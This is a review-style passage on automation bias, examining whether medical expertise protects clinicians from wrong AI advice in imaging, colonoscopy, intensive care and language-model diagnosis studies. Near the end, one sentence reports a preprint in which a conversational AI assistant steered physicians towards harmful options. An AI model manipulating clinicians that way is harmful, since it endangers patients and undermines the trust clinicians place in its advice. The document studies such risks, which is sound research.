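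Some of the positive results for explanations come from specialists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% in the group given unexplained advice and 83.8% in the group given explained advice. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

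Average performance can improve because people trust good advice more, even if they get no better at spotting bad advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) measured the two effects separately. In the study, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Participants received its answer in one of four formats, and the written explanations came from GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images.

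| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not make them better at judging its advice. They still produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. If these effects held at other levels of accuracy, a written explanation would help the public more than an answer alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

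The explanations rarely described features that were not there. More often they applied the textbook signs of melanoma to ambiguous features, for example by pointing out that one half of an unusual but harmless mole did not match the other. A dermatologist knows how much asymmetry is normal, but someone without training cannot tell whether the mismatch matters.

### How well did the family doctors hold up?

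Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease in each of 12 photographs without a list of options. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy in any of the four formats, and the researchers conclude that medical training protected them.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the doctors had very little accuracy to lose. Unaided, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each doctor's 12 images, or about 380 judgements in total. If the doctors were as accurate on those images as on the rest, wrong advice could have made only about 44 correct answers wrong, spread over four formats. The public started at 69.7% on a simpler task with two possible answers, so the two groups' losses are not comparable, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

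The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they got no images right when the AI was wrong, and the share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But if the AI was wrong on two or three images, someone who names the right disease 11.5% of the time would get every one of those images wrong about three times in four, even if they ignored the AI. Some of the difference between students and doctors may therefore come from the doctors knowing more about skin disease. The comparison points in the same direction as the radiology and dermatology experiments, but it cannot show how much training protects against a persuasive explanation.

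Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. Their accuracy rose most in that format, by 25.8 points compared with 17.7 with a written explanation, but the group was so small that this difference could easily be chance.

The written explanations seem to have made the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. The other formats weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. Among the public, written explanations weakened it. This is the study's best evidence that the same text can help a trained reader judge a case and mislead an untrained one. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors check an explanation against a diagnosis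 they already have in mind, while other people use it to form their opinion.

If so, doctors who see the explanation before they have a diagnosis in mind should lose some of this protection. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. Among doctors given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher with this order. Each of the eight combinations of format and order had only about 19 doctors, so the difference is about four people.

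According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a HealthManagement article on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists performed best and relied on the advice more appropriately when written explanations gave step-by-step reasoning. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use themselves, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The brain MRI study gave its radiologists such lists on the hard cases.

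Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons at all. A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, and they say that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell right from wrong. They cite a study of paediatric care in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The gains among radiologists and dermatologists are evidence against a blanket ban, but they do not address the concern that explanations may not help clinicians recognise wrong advice. A radiologist can also check a written reason against the image, even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer.

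### Showing how certain the AI is

A confidence score could help readers more directly by showing which suggestions to doubt. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested this with clinicians. In one, 91 clinicians used a program that displayed its certainty to help them diagnose heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart. Their performance improved overall but fell when the program displayed high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking its suggestions.

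Jackson and colleagues summarise the other study as showing that explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. The 2022 experiment was narrower than that. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine, most of them residents, read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice. Every doctor received an explanation, either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison.

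When the advice was correct, doctors were 92.8% accurate with the boxes and 85.3% accurate with the example images. The benefit of the boxes was clear for radiologists only when the AI's stated confidence was low (65% to 79%), and for the other doctors only when it was high (80% to 94%). Radiologists may have doubted an uncertain suggestion until a box let them check it, while the other doctors may have been persuaded by a precise box and high stated confidence. Because this pattern concerns only correct advice, it shows how explanations can reduce under-reliance among specialists, but not that specialists used them to catch errors.

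When the advice was wrong, doctors' accuracy was 23.6% with the boxes and 26.1% with the examples, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes led doctors to accept advice faster whether it was right or wrong. The confidence scores could not have helped anyone spot the errors, because the researchers had assigned them at random. A real system's scores would be informative if advice with higher scores were right more often. The experiment therefore shows how doctors react to confidence scores, but not how well they would use informative ones.

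The endoscopy videos unintentionally contained a more informative signal. The AI's highlighting sometimes stayed in place for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered on and off. It was steady in 82% of the cases where examiners changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 38% of the cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Many of the harmful changes therefore followed visibly unstable output, and the examiners who made them had also tended to be less sure of their own answers. Roser and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's uncertainty as a probability, but they did not test this.

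## Years of experience compared with measured skill

Reviewers with the most years in practice are often the most accurate, so grouping people by seniority in a study can make an effect of skill look like an effect of experience.

The review by Jackson and colleagues provides weak support for choosing reviewers by seniority. Only four of its 11 studies of what clinicians did with AI advice found that experts followed it less often. In one of those four, the dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, extra years of practice made very little difference.

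The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues is one of two in the review that found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. Its experts were radiologists, and years of experience did not predict susceptibility, so the benefit came from task expertise. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it left out the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, whose participants included five senior readers.

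Expertise was more consistently linked to opinions of AI. In four of five studies, experts trusted it less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mostly predicts how readily a clinician accepts advice, and that the effect on accuracy depends on whether the clinician or the AI is better at the task.

In the eardrum study, readers with more years of experience were more resistant to incorrect AI advice. Hedman and colleagues calculated an index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means the AI drew readers towards the wrong diagnosis. It fell step by step from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. A similar index of how much readers stuck to their own wrong diagnoses fell from 1.1 to 0.68. But the senior doctors were also the most accurate without AI, so the indices cannot separate the effect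 of experience from that of skill.

### Who gained from AI on chest X-rays

A reanalysis published in 2024 tested years of experience and skill separately. It covered 140 of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. These radiologists read 324 patients' X-rays for 15 possible findings. The error was the distance between a radiologist's probability for a finding and the specialists' answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. A radiologist's gain from AI was the error without it minus the error with it.

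With AI, individual radiologists' results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, while their errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. After allowing for chance variation, the researchers found that the half who did better with AI gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. A characteristic that perfectly predicted gains would therefore separate two groups whose averages differed by 0.83 points.

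The researchers tested whether three characteristics that a hospital could look up predicted which radiologists gained: having more than six years' experience (the median), specialising in chest imaging, and having used AI tools before. None did, alone or together. When they combined all three, the group they expected to gain less gained 0.09 points and the group they expected to gain more gained 0.07. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but not one close to 0.83.

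Unaided accuracy did not reliably predict gains either, although a careless calculation would have suggested that it did.

### Why weak readers can seem to gain the most

A radiologist who has an unlucky session without AI will usually do better in the next one with it, even if the AI is useless. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes a radiologist who was lucky when working alone seem to have been harmed by the AI. Martin avoided both errors by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another.

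When the 2024 researchers used the same cases to measure unaided error and gain from AI, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points more gain, a highly statistically significant link. Regression to the mean had created this link, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. The table divides the range of unaided error into five bands.

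| Unaided error | Gain from AI, same cases | Gain from AI, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second band | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Third band | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fourth band | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Largest | 0.4 | −0.4 |

When the same cases are used to measure both readers' skill and the effect of AI, AI appears to harm the strongest readers and help most of the others. When separate cases are used, the loss among the strongest readers shrinks to 0.3 points, which could be zero. Luck can also hide a true link between skill and the effect of AI, because a short test measures skill poorly, and the researchers adjusted for this as well. A link did appear for three of the 15 findings, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 15 tests.

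Radiologists who made smaller errors alone still usually made smaller errors with AI. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in five datasets in which people judged the same cases with and without AI. Testing unaided accuracy can therefore help identify who will be most accurate with AI, even if it cannot identify whom the AI will improve.

### When the AI is badly wrong

The size of the AI's own error had a much clearer effect than any characteristic of the radiologists.

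| Distance of the AI's prediction from the right answer | Radiologists' gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 |
| 20–40 points | −1.5 |
| 40–60 points | −3.6 |
| 60–80 points | −6.6 |
| Over 80 points | −16.8 |

Radiologists' answers got worse by about 3 to 5 points when the AI's predictions were 20 to 60 points too high, but improved by 2 to 3 points when the predictions were too low by the same amount. The researchers caution against inferring a psychological cause, because the AI's prediction, the radiologist's own view and the patient's condition all vary together. The result also doesn't mean that false reassurance is harmless, because an average over 15 findings, many of them rare, is a poor guide to how often radiologists miss a cancer that the AI has not flagged.

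Average gain also doesn't measure resistance to wrong advice. If a reader and an AI are equally accurate, the reader's average gain is zero whether they ignore the AI or always copy it, but a reader who always copies it adopts all of its errors. In the art experiment that Liu analysed, accuracy on the five images with misleading advice had a correlation of −0.42 with accuracy on the 19 with correct advice. The correlation was weaker among dermatologists.

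Large AI errors were also rare in the chest X-ray data. The AI was off by more than 80 points for 371 of the radiologists' judgements and by less than 20 points for 176,130. Years of experience or measured skill could matter a great deal for those 371 judgements and still barely change a radiologist's average gain.

### Older software and the strongest readers

Regression to the mean also casts doubt on an older finding that computer advice harms the best readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed an experiment with computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The original study, published in 2004, had 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without.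 The original researchers found no significant overall effect and no sign that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that help for some readers had cancelled out harm to others. They measured skill by a reader's discriminating ability without CAD:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. A reader who detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 85% of healthy women scores 0.65. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then modelled how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD, and looked for combinations of ability and difficulty where the two estimates differed.

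| | 44 weaker readers, 45 easier cancers | Six strongest readers, 15 hardest cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without CAD | 0.898 | 0.404 |
| Change with CAD | +0.016 | −0.145 |
| 95% confidence interval for the size of the change | 0.003 to 0.028 | 0.034 to 0.257 |
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 37 of 45 | 4 of 15 |

With CAD, the weaker readers recalled about 32 more cancers in nearly 2,000 readings, and the strongest readers recalled about 13 fewer in 89 readings. One plausible explanation for the strongest readers' losses is that a strong reader notices a faint cancer but dismisses it because the software has not marked it. The experienced breast-screening readers in the recent eye-tracking study also missed more of the cancers that the AI had not flagged. In separate experiments, Povyakalo's team used mammograms chosen so that CAD failed to mark many of the cancers, and radiologists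 detected significantly fewer cancers with CAD than without it.

The claim about the strongest readers is exploratory. The researchers chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after seeing where their model showed harm and help. The confidence intervals do not account for that choice, and the strong group had only six readers.

Povyakalo and colleagues also used the same unaided readings to select the six readers and as the baseline for measuring their loss. They doubted that regression to the mean had much effect, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity (p = 0.08). But without CAD, the six had found 40% of the hardest cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. If that 11-point lead was mostly luck, most of it would have disappeared in the other session, which alone would explain much of the 14.5-point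 fall.

Other results from the model are hard to reconcile with the idea that CAD misled the best readers. The largest estimated loss for a top reader, 43 points, was on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, so wrong advice could not have caused it. When the researchers modelled the cancers found at screening separately from those that screening had missed, the weakest reader had the largest losses in both sets. A new experiment that measured skill on separate mammograms could test the idea properly.

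### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Radiologists can also learn to check a particular AI system well, and this skill depends more on time spent with the system than on time in the profession. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day. They had 5 to 33 years of experience in radiology, but all had used AI for four years. Several had learned which findings their system tended to get wrong and rechecked those more carefully. Common false alarms included nipple shadows and heart monitor leads.

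Interviewees can describe careful habits that they do not always follow, and nobody tested whether the rechecking caught errors. Some of the radiologists thought new graduates were more likely to accept the AI's output without question. One described colleagues who accept a wrong answer because they are afraid to argue with the AI.

Most reader studies cannot detect whether readers learn an AI system's habits, because the readers use an unfamiliar system for only a few dozen cases. Past use of AI tools did not predict gains in the 2024 reanalysis, but it counted experience with any AI tool, and knowing one system's habits may help little with another. The falling rejection rate in the hospital data on blood clots in the lungs could reflect this kind of learning, but the data cannot confirm it.

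### Losing skill through AI use

A doctor's skill can decline even as their years in practice increase. If AI takes over part of a task, its users may get worse at that part and so become less able to notice the AI's mistakes. Sánchez found direct evidence of such a decline in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

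Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had 27.6 years' experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection rates did not differ significantly by years since graduation.

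Endoscopists who are used to AI may wait for its marks instead of searching for themselves. An earlier experiment found that their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. But the Polish study was not randomised, and other things changed between its two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists might find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

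The colonoscopies with AI in the second period also had a puzzlingly low detection rate of 25.3%. The same endoscopists had a higher rate without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made up for only part of the lost skill. Alternatively, the patients or the workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Regression to the mean may also have contributed, as the researchers acknowledge. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls.

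| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |

Regression to the mean alone would have tended to raise the lowest detection rates, but all four rates fell. Something probably reduced detection across the centres, but the study cannot establish that it was the AI.

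In one published reply, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the result may reflect "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That condition is hard to meet for anyone whose job is to check the AI, because the skill they would practise less is the one they need to find what it missed. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

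A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They called endoscopists experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

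| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the six experienced endoscopists did better afterwards and three did worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so a loss of skill might fade after AI use ends. The Norwegian results also do not rule out a modest loss, and some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

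In the trial, more years of experience also did not mean higher measured skill. The inexperienced group found polyps more often than the experienced group in every phase, even though it saw more patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found far fewer polyps. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced endoscopists may have inspected the bowel more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps. Individual detection rates before AI ranged from 12% to 37% among the experienced endoscopists and from 22% to 46% among the inexperienced, so the label was a poor guide to any one endoscopist's performance.

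Only the inexperienced group gained while the AI was on. By contrast, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which detection rose regardless of the endoscopist's skill.

Measured skill may be a better guide than experience to who learns from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, discusses a three-year study at one centre that grouped endoscopists by their detection rate before AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies became better at working without AI, while the rest neither improved nor declined. The improvement may have had other causes over three years, and the study team included developers of the AI system. The editorial contrasts this with the Polish result, which it wrongly describes as a decline especially among less experienced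 endoscopists, although all 19 were highly experienced.

Little is known about whether trainees who learn with AI become good at working without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised detection while in use, but named later unaided performance as the priority for research. An experiment outside medicine gives some reason for concern. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI and human skill, describes a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain.

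## Beyond medical images: treatment decisions, language models and other professions

A radiologist who doubts an AI's suggestion can look at the image again, but in other decisions there is less to check the advice against. A doctor choosing a drug may have to judge by how patients do afterwards, and a doctor listening to a patient partly chooses the evidence by deciding what to ask next. Experiments on such decisions are fewer and mostly smaller than those on images, and several have found little or no difference in susceptibility between junior and senior people.

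### Physicians who could have learned that the AI was wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover an AI's mistake from the results of their own treatments. Its two online experiments included 223 physicians with an average of about 12 years' experience. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

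The drug had the same effect in both groups, so the labels were irrelevant. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was how much the drug raised the recovery rate, in percentage points.

| | Experiment with a working drug | Experiment with a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
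| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians failed to learn that the two groups responded alike, and those who had the useless drug also failed to learn that it did nothing.

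The physicians' own treatment choices helped make the AI's labels look right. In the experiment with the working drug, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered, purely because more of the first group had received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. In a real clinic, about five fewer of each physician's patients would have recovered because of the wrong labels.

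Some of this trust in the labels is defensible. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance can easily hide a real 18-point difference in recovery rates, which is about the difference the physicians believed in. A physician who assumed the AI had learned from thousands of patients could reasonably keep trusting it after seeing 60. In the physicians' defence, Vinas and colleagues also note that they had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, and that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

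That defence does not apply to the useless drug. A typical physician in that experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and both groups recovered at the same rate. With so few patients, luck could make a useless drug seem to raise recovery by 20 points, but hardly by 50 or 70, and it should have averaged out across 118 physicians. The AI probably caused only part of the error. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group of physicians working without labels.

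The same researchers had run a similar pair of experiments, published in 2025, with anonymous internet users, who made the same mistakes. The researchers did not test whether the physicians were less affected than these users. Medical training could help little in this task because the disease and drug were invented. The result is therefore better evidence of how much a professional title helps without task expertise than of how specialists perform in their own field.

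In the experiment with the working drug, the physicians also rated how reliable the AI was and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Neither measure predicted how often they gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels.

### Drug doses in intensive care

Intensive care doctors can compare a recommended dose with what they know of the drug. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the doses that a made-up AI recommended and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give them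 automatically. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Seniors, who had at least five years of experience in intensive care, stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and juniors stopped 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, 70% of the time compared with 28% for seniors. If a request for help counts as catching the error, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%.

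The juniors' 94% is reassuring about the ward as a whole but is little evidence that they can recognise a bad dose. Someone who asks for help with most patients will pass most of the unsafe doses to a senior doctor, even without spotting them. Asking for help also works only if a senior doctor is available and does not make the same mistake.

The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data fixated 37% more often on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones. But they did not return to the chart or the monitor any more often after an unsafe recommendation. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and the unsafe doses were extreme, so many probably saw at once that something was wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at stopping errors than they would be in practice.

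Experience seems to make little difference to how far doctors follow AI recommendations that are not extreme. In an earlier experiment by the same team, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors read sepsis cases, some of which included doses suggested by a system called AI Clinician. Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion set fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patient without it.

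Doctors' years of experience were unrelated to how close their fluid doses came to the AI's. More experienced doctors came very slightly closer to the AI's vasopressor dose, but the correlation was only 0.09. Senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.2 out of five, against 2.6 for doctors in training, although this difference could also be due to chance. Because nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, the experiment could measure how much the AI influenced doctors, but not whether following its advice was over-reliance or good judgement.

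### Diagnosis from records and conversations

In the written breast cases, advanced residents almost always recognised bad advice that misled early residents. A much smaller study of autism found a similar contrast. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to read children's medical records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Eleven had completed their medical training, and ten were students or trainees. Each judged four real cases, two of them with software that underlined descriptions of behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. The cases came from a pool of eight, and the software suggested the wrong diagnosis for two of them.

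| | Trainees | Fully trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the software | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Right after a correct suggestion | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Right after a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Overall, the clinicians were right 62.5% of the time after a correct suggestion and 40.0% after a wrong one. Leroy and colleagues report that the effect of a wrong suggestion depended significantly on training (p = 0.031). But only ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, and an exact test comparing the two groups on those ten gives p ≈ 0.08.

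In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the record stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Both trainees who saw the suggestion got the case wrong, while three of the four who read the record without the software got it right. Among the fully trained clinicians, two of the four who saw the suggestion got the case right, and both who worked without it got it wrong. Taken literally, these results mean that the wrong suggestion helped the fully trained clinicians, which shows how unstable such small numbers are.

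Leroy and colleagues also infer that trained clinicians relied too much on their own judgement, because they did worse than the trainees after correct suggestions, but the difference was two decisions out of 16. The groups differed more clearly in confidence, which the researchers scored from zero to two. With the software, the trainees' confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. The trained clinicians' confidence hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.50.

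A simulation of primary care measured how many of an AI's mistakes doctors would make without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors from the Madrid region held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed every conversation and proposed diagnoses. The doctors could see its proposals in 140 consultations but not in the other 120.

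When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The comparison implies that doctors would have made most of the 29 mistakes anyway, because the symptoms that misled the AI also misled them. Seeing the wrong suggestion may have raised the match rate by about 17 percentage points, but the study was too small to exclude either no effect or an effect twice as large (p = 0.09).

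The AI was wrong so often because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Its advice still helped overall. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and their lists included the right one in 75% of consultations when they could see the advice and 65% when they could not.

Cusacovich and colleagues compared the doctors by unaided accuracy, not by seniority. The least accurate quarter gained 35 points from the AI, and the most accurate quarter lost three, a loss that could be due to chance. Regression to the mean could explain this pattern, because the researchers used the same unaided consultations, about nine per doctor, both to rank the doctors and as their baseline. They describe the result as a hypothesis to test. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

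### Wrong answers from language models

Language models could make wrong advice harder to resist because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. But several experiments show that physicians accept wrong answers from language models, including physicians trained to question them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put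 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation harmed the physicians who read it, because three of the six cases came with sound advice even in the group that received errors, and consulting the model was optional. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, but it cannot show whether the training reduced it, because there was no group of untrained physicians.

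People can doubt a language model's answer and still accept it, as some doctors seem to have done with chest X-ray advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

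They accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had misled them. After adjustment for other factors, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a scale from one to seven, so they could evidently sense some of the errors.

When a recommendation was wrong, trust fell about 0.7 points further among participants with more than ten years' experience than among the others, although the experienced group trusted the AI no less overall. This suggests that they were better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. But Choudhury and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only trust ratings. Those are a weak substitute for decisions, because participants in this study often trusted a recommendation less and accepted it anyway. Most participants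 were also nurses, who are not usually responsible for diagnosis.

Junior doctors and non-specialists may gain more than experts from language models when the advice is sound. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, found that language model support raised the accuracy of treatment decisions from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Experts had less room to improve, and their gains were not statistically significant. The study did not test the effect of deliberately wrong advice.

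*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026; October preprint) found that clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from an AI assistant that steered them towards harmful options.

### Pilots and forecasters

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where cockpit computers had taken over much of the work of monitoring a flight. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave false information. Pilots with more flying experience were, if anything, less likely to notice the failures. Some pilots remembered seeing evidence that confirmed a false warning when there had been none. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and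 made fewer errors.

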